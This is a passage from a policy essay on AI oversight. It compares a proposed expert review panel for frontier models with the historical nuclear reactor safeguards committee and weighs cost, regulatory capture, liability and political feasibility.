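For the same money, the government could hire about 33 more full-time testers, assuming each costs as much as the committee's average support staff member. That may well be the better use of the money at first. Without good test results, panel members can only exchange opinions, and *TASTE* reports discouraging levels of agreement among those. In the hypothetical case, the panel could improve the evidence only because the testers had time to produce 60 more incidents.

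But more money would not make the testers independent. CAISI would still have to help the industry it examines, and would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A government with a small budget should probably first pay for testers and secure their access by law, then add the panel once there is regular work to review. The AEC started with the panel, but Teller's committee could do much of its analysis on paper.

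### The case against both

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a big company would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan does not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. The arithmetic supports his point, since a review that cost a company $1 million in staff time would be 0.1% of a $1 billion training budget but 10% of a $10 million one. Whatever his motives, Amodei also runs a company that could benefit from the plan.

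VandeHei and Allen answer that small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. That is a reason to watch small models, but giving them all the same review would make the cost problem worse. Limiting the panel to the most capable models would meet more of the objection. The government could also pay for the review. Bowen and colleagues note that the reactor committee's costs come out of the NRC's budget and are not billed to each applicant, although companies still pay for their own preparation. If Congress exempted small developers and covered the panel's costs, the charge of capture would be much weaker.

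Others think the government should do little or nothing. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies, not Congress, were responsible for making their products safe. A company knows its own model best, and a slow or mistaken review could deprive people of a useful product. But companies are racing one another, and several of their leaders say they want shared limits for that reason.

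A favorable letter from an AI panel should not protect a developer in court. If it did, companies would have a strong reason to seek the letter and less reason to fix anything the panel had missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules, and that liability alone is not enough. The 1957 reactor law, by contrast, limited the industry's liability while making the committee's review compulsory.

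Lifland thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. People who want limits this strict can object that a panel approving one model at a time could make each step look reasonable while the industry as a whole moved toward something nobody could control. This happened on a smaller scale in the 1960s, when the committee kept approving large reactors although nobody had solved the problem of a molten core. A panel could warn about the overall direction in a general letter, but it could not negotiate a slowdown with China.

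Any American law will be hard to pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration, which prefers light regulation, to veto heavy regulation. Developers could set up a voluntary panel in the meantime. The reactor committee worked for ten years without a law, but the AEC owned the reactors and could insist on seeing the plans. A voluntary AI panel would see only what each developer chose to show it, and a developer could withdraw after the first unfavorable letter.
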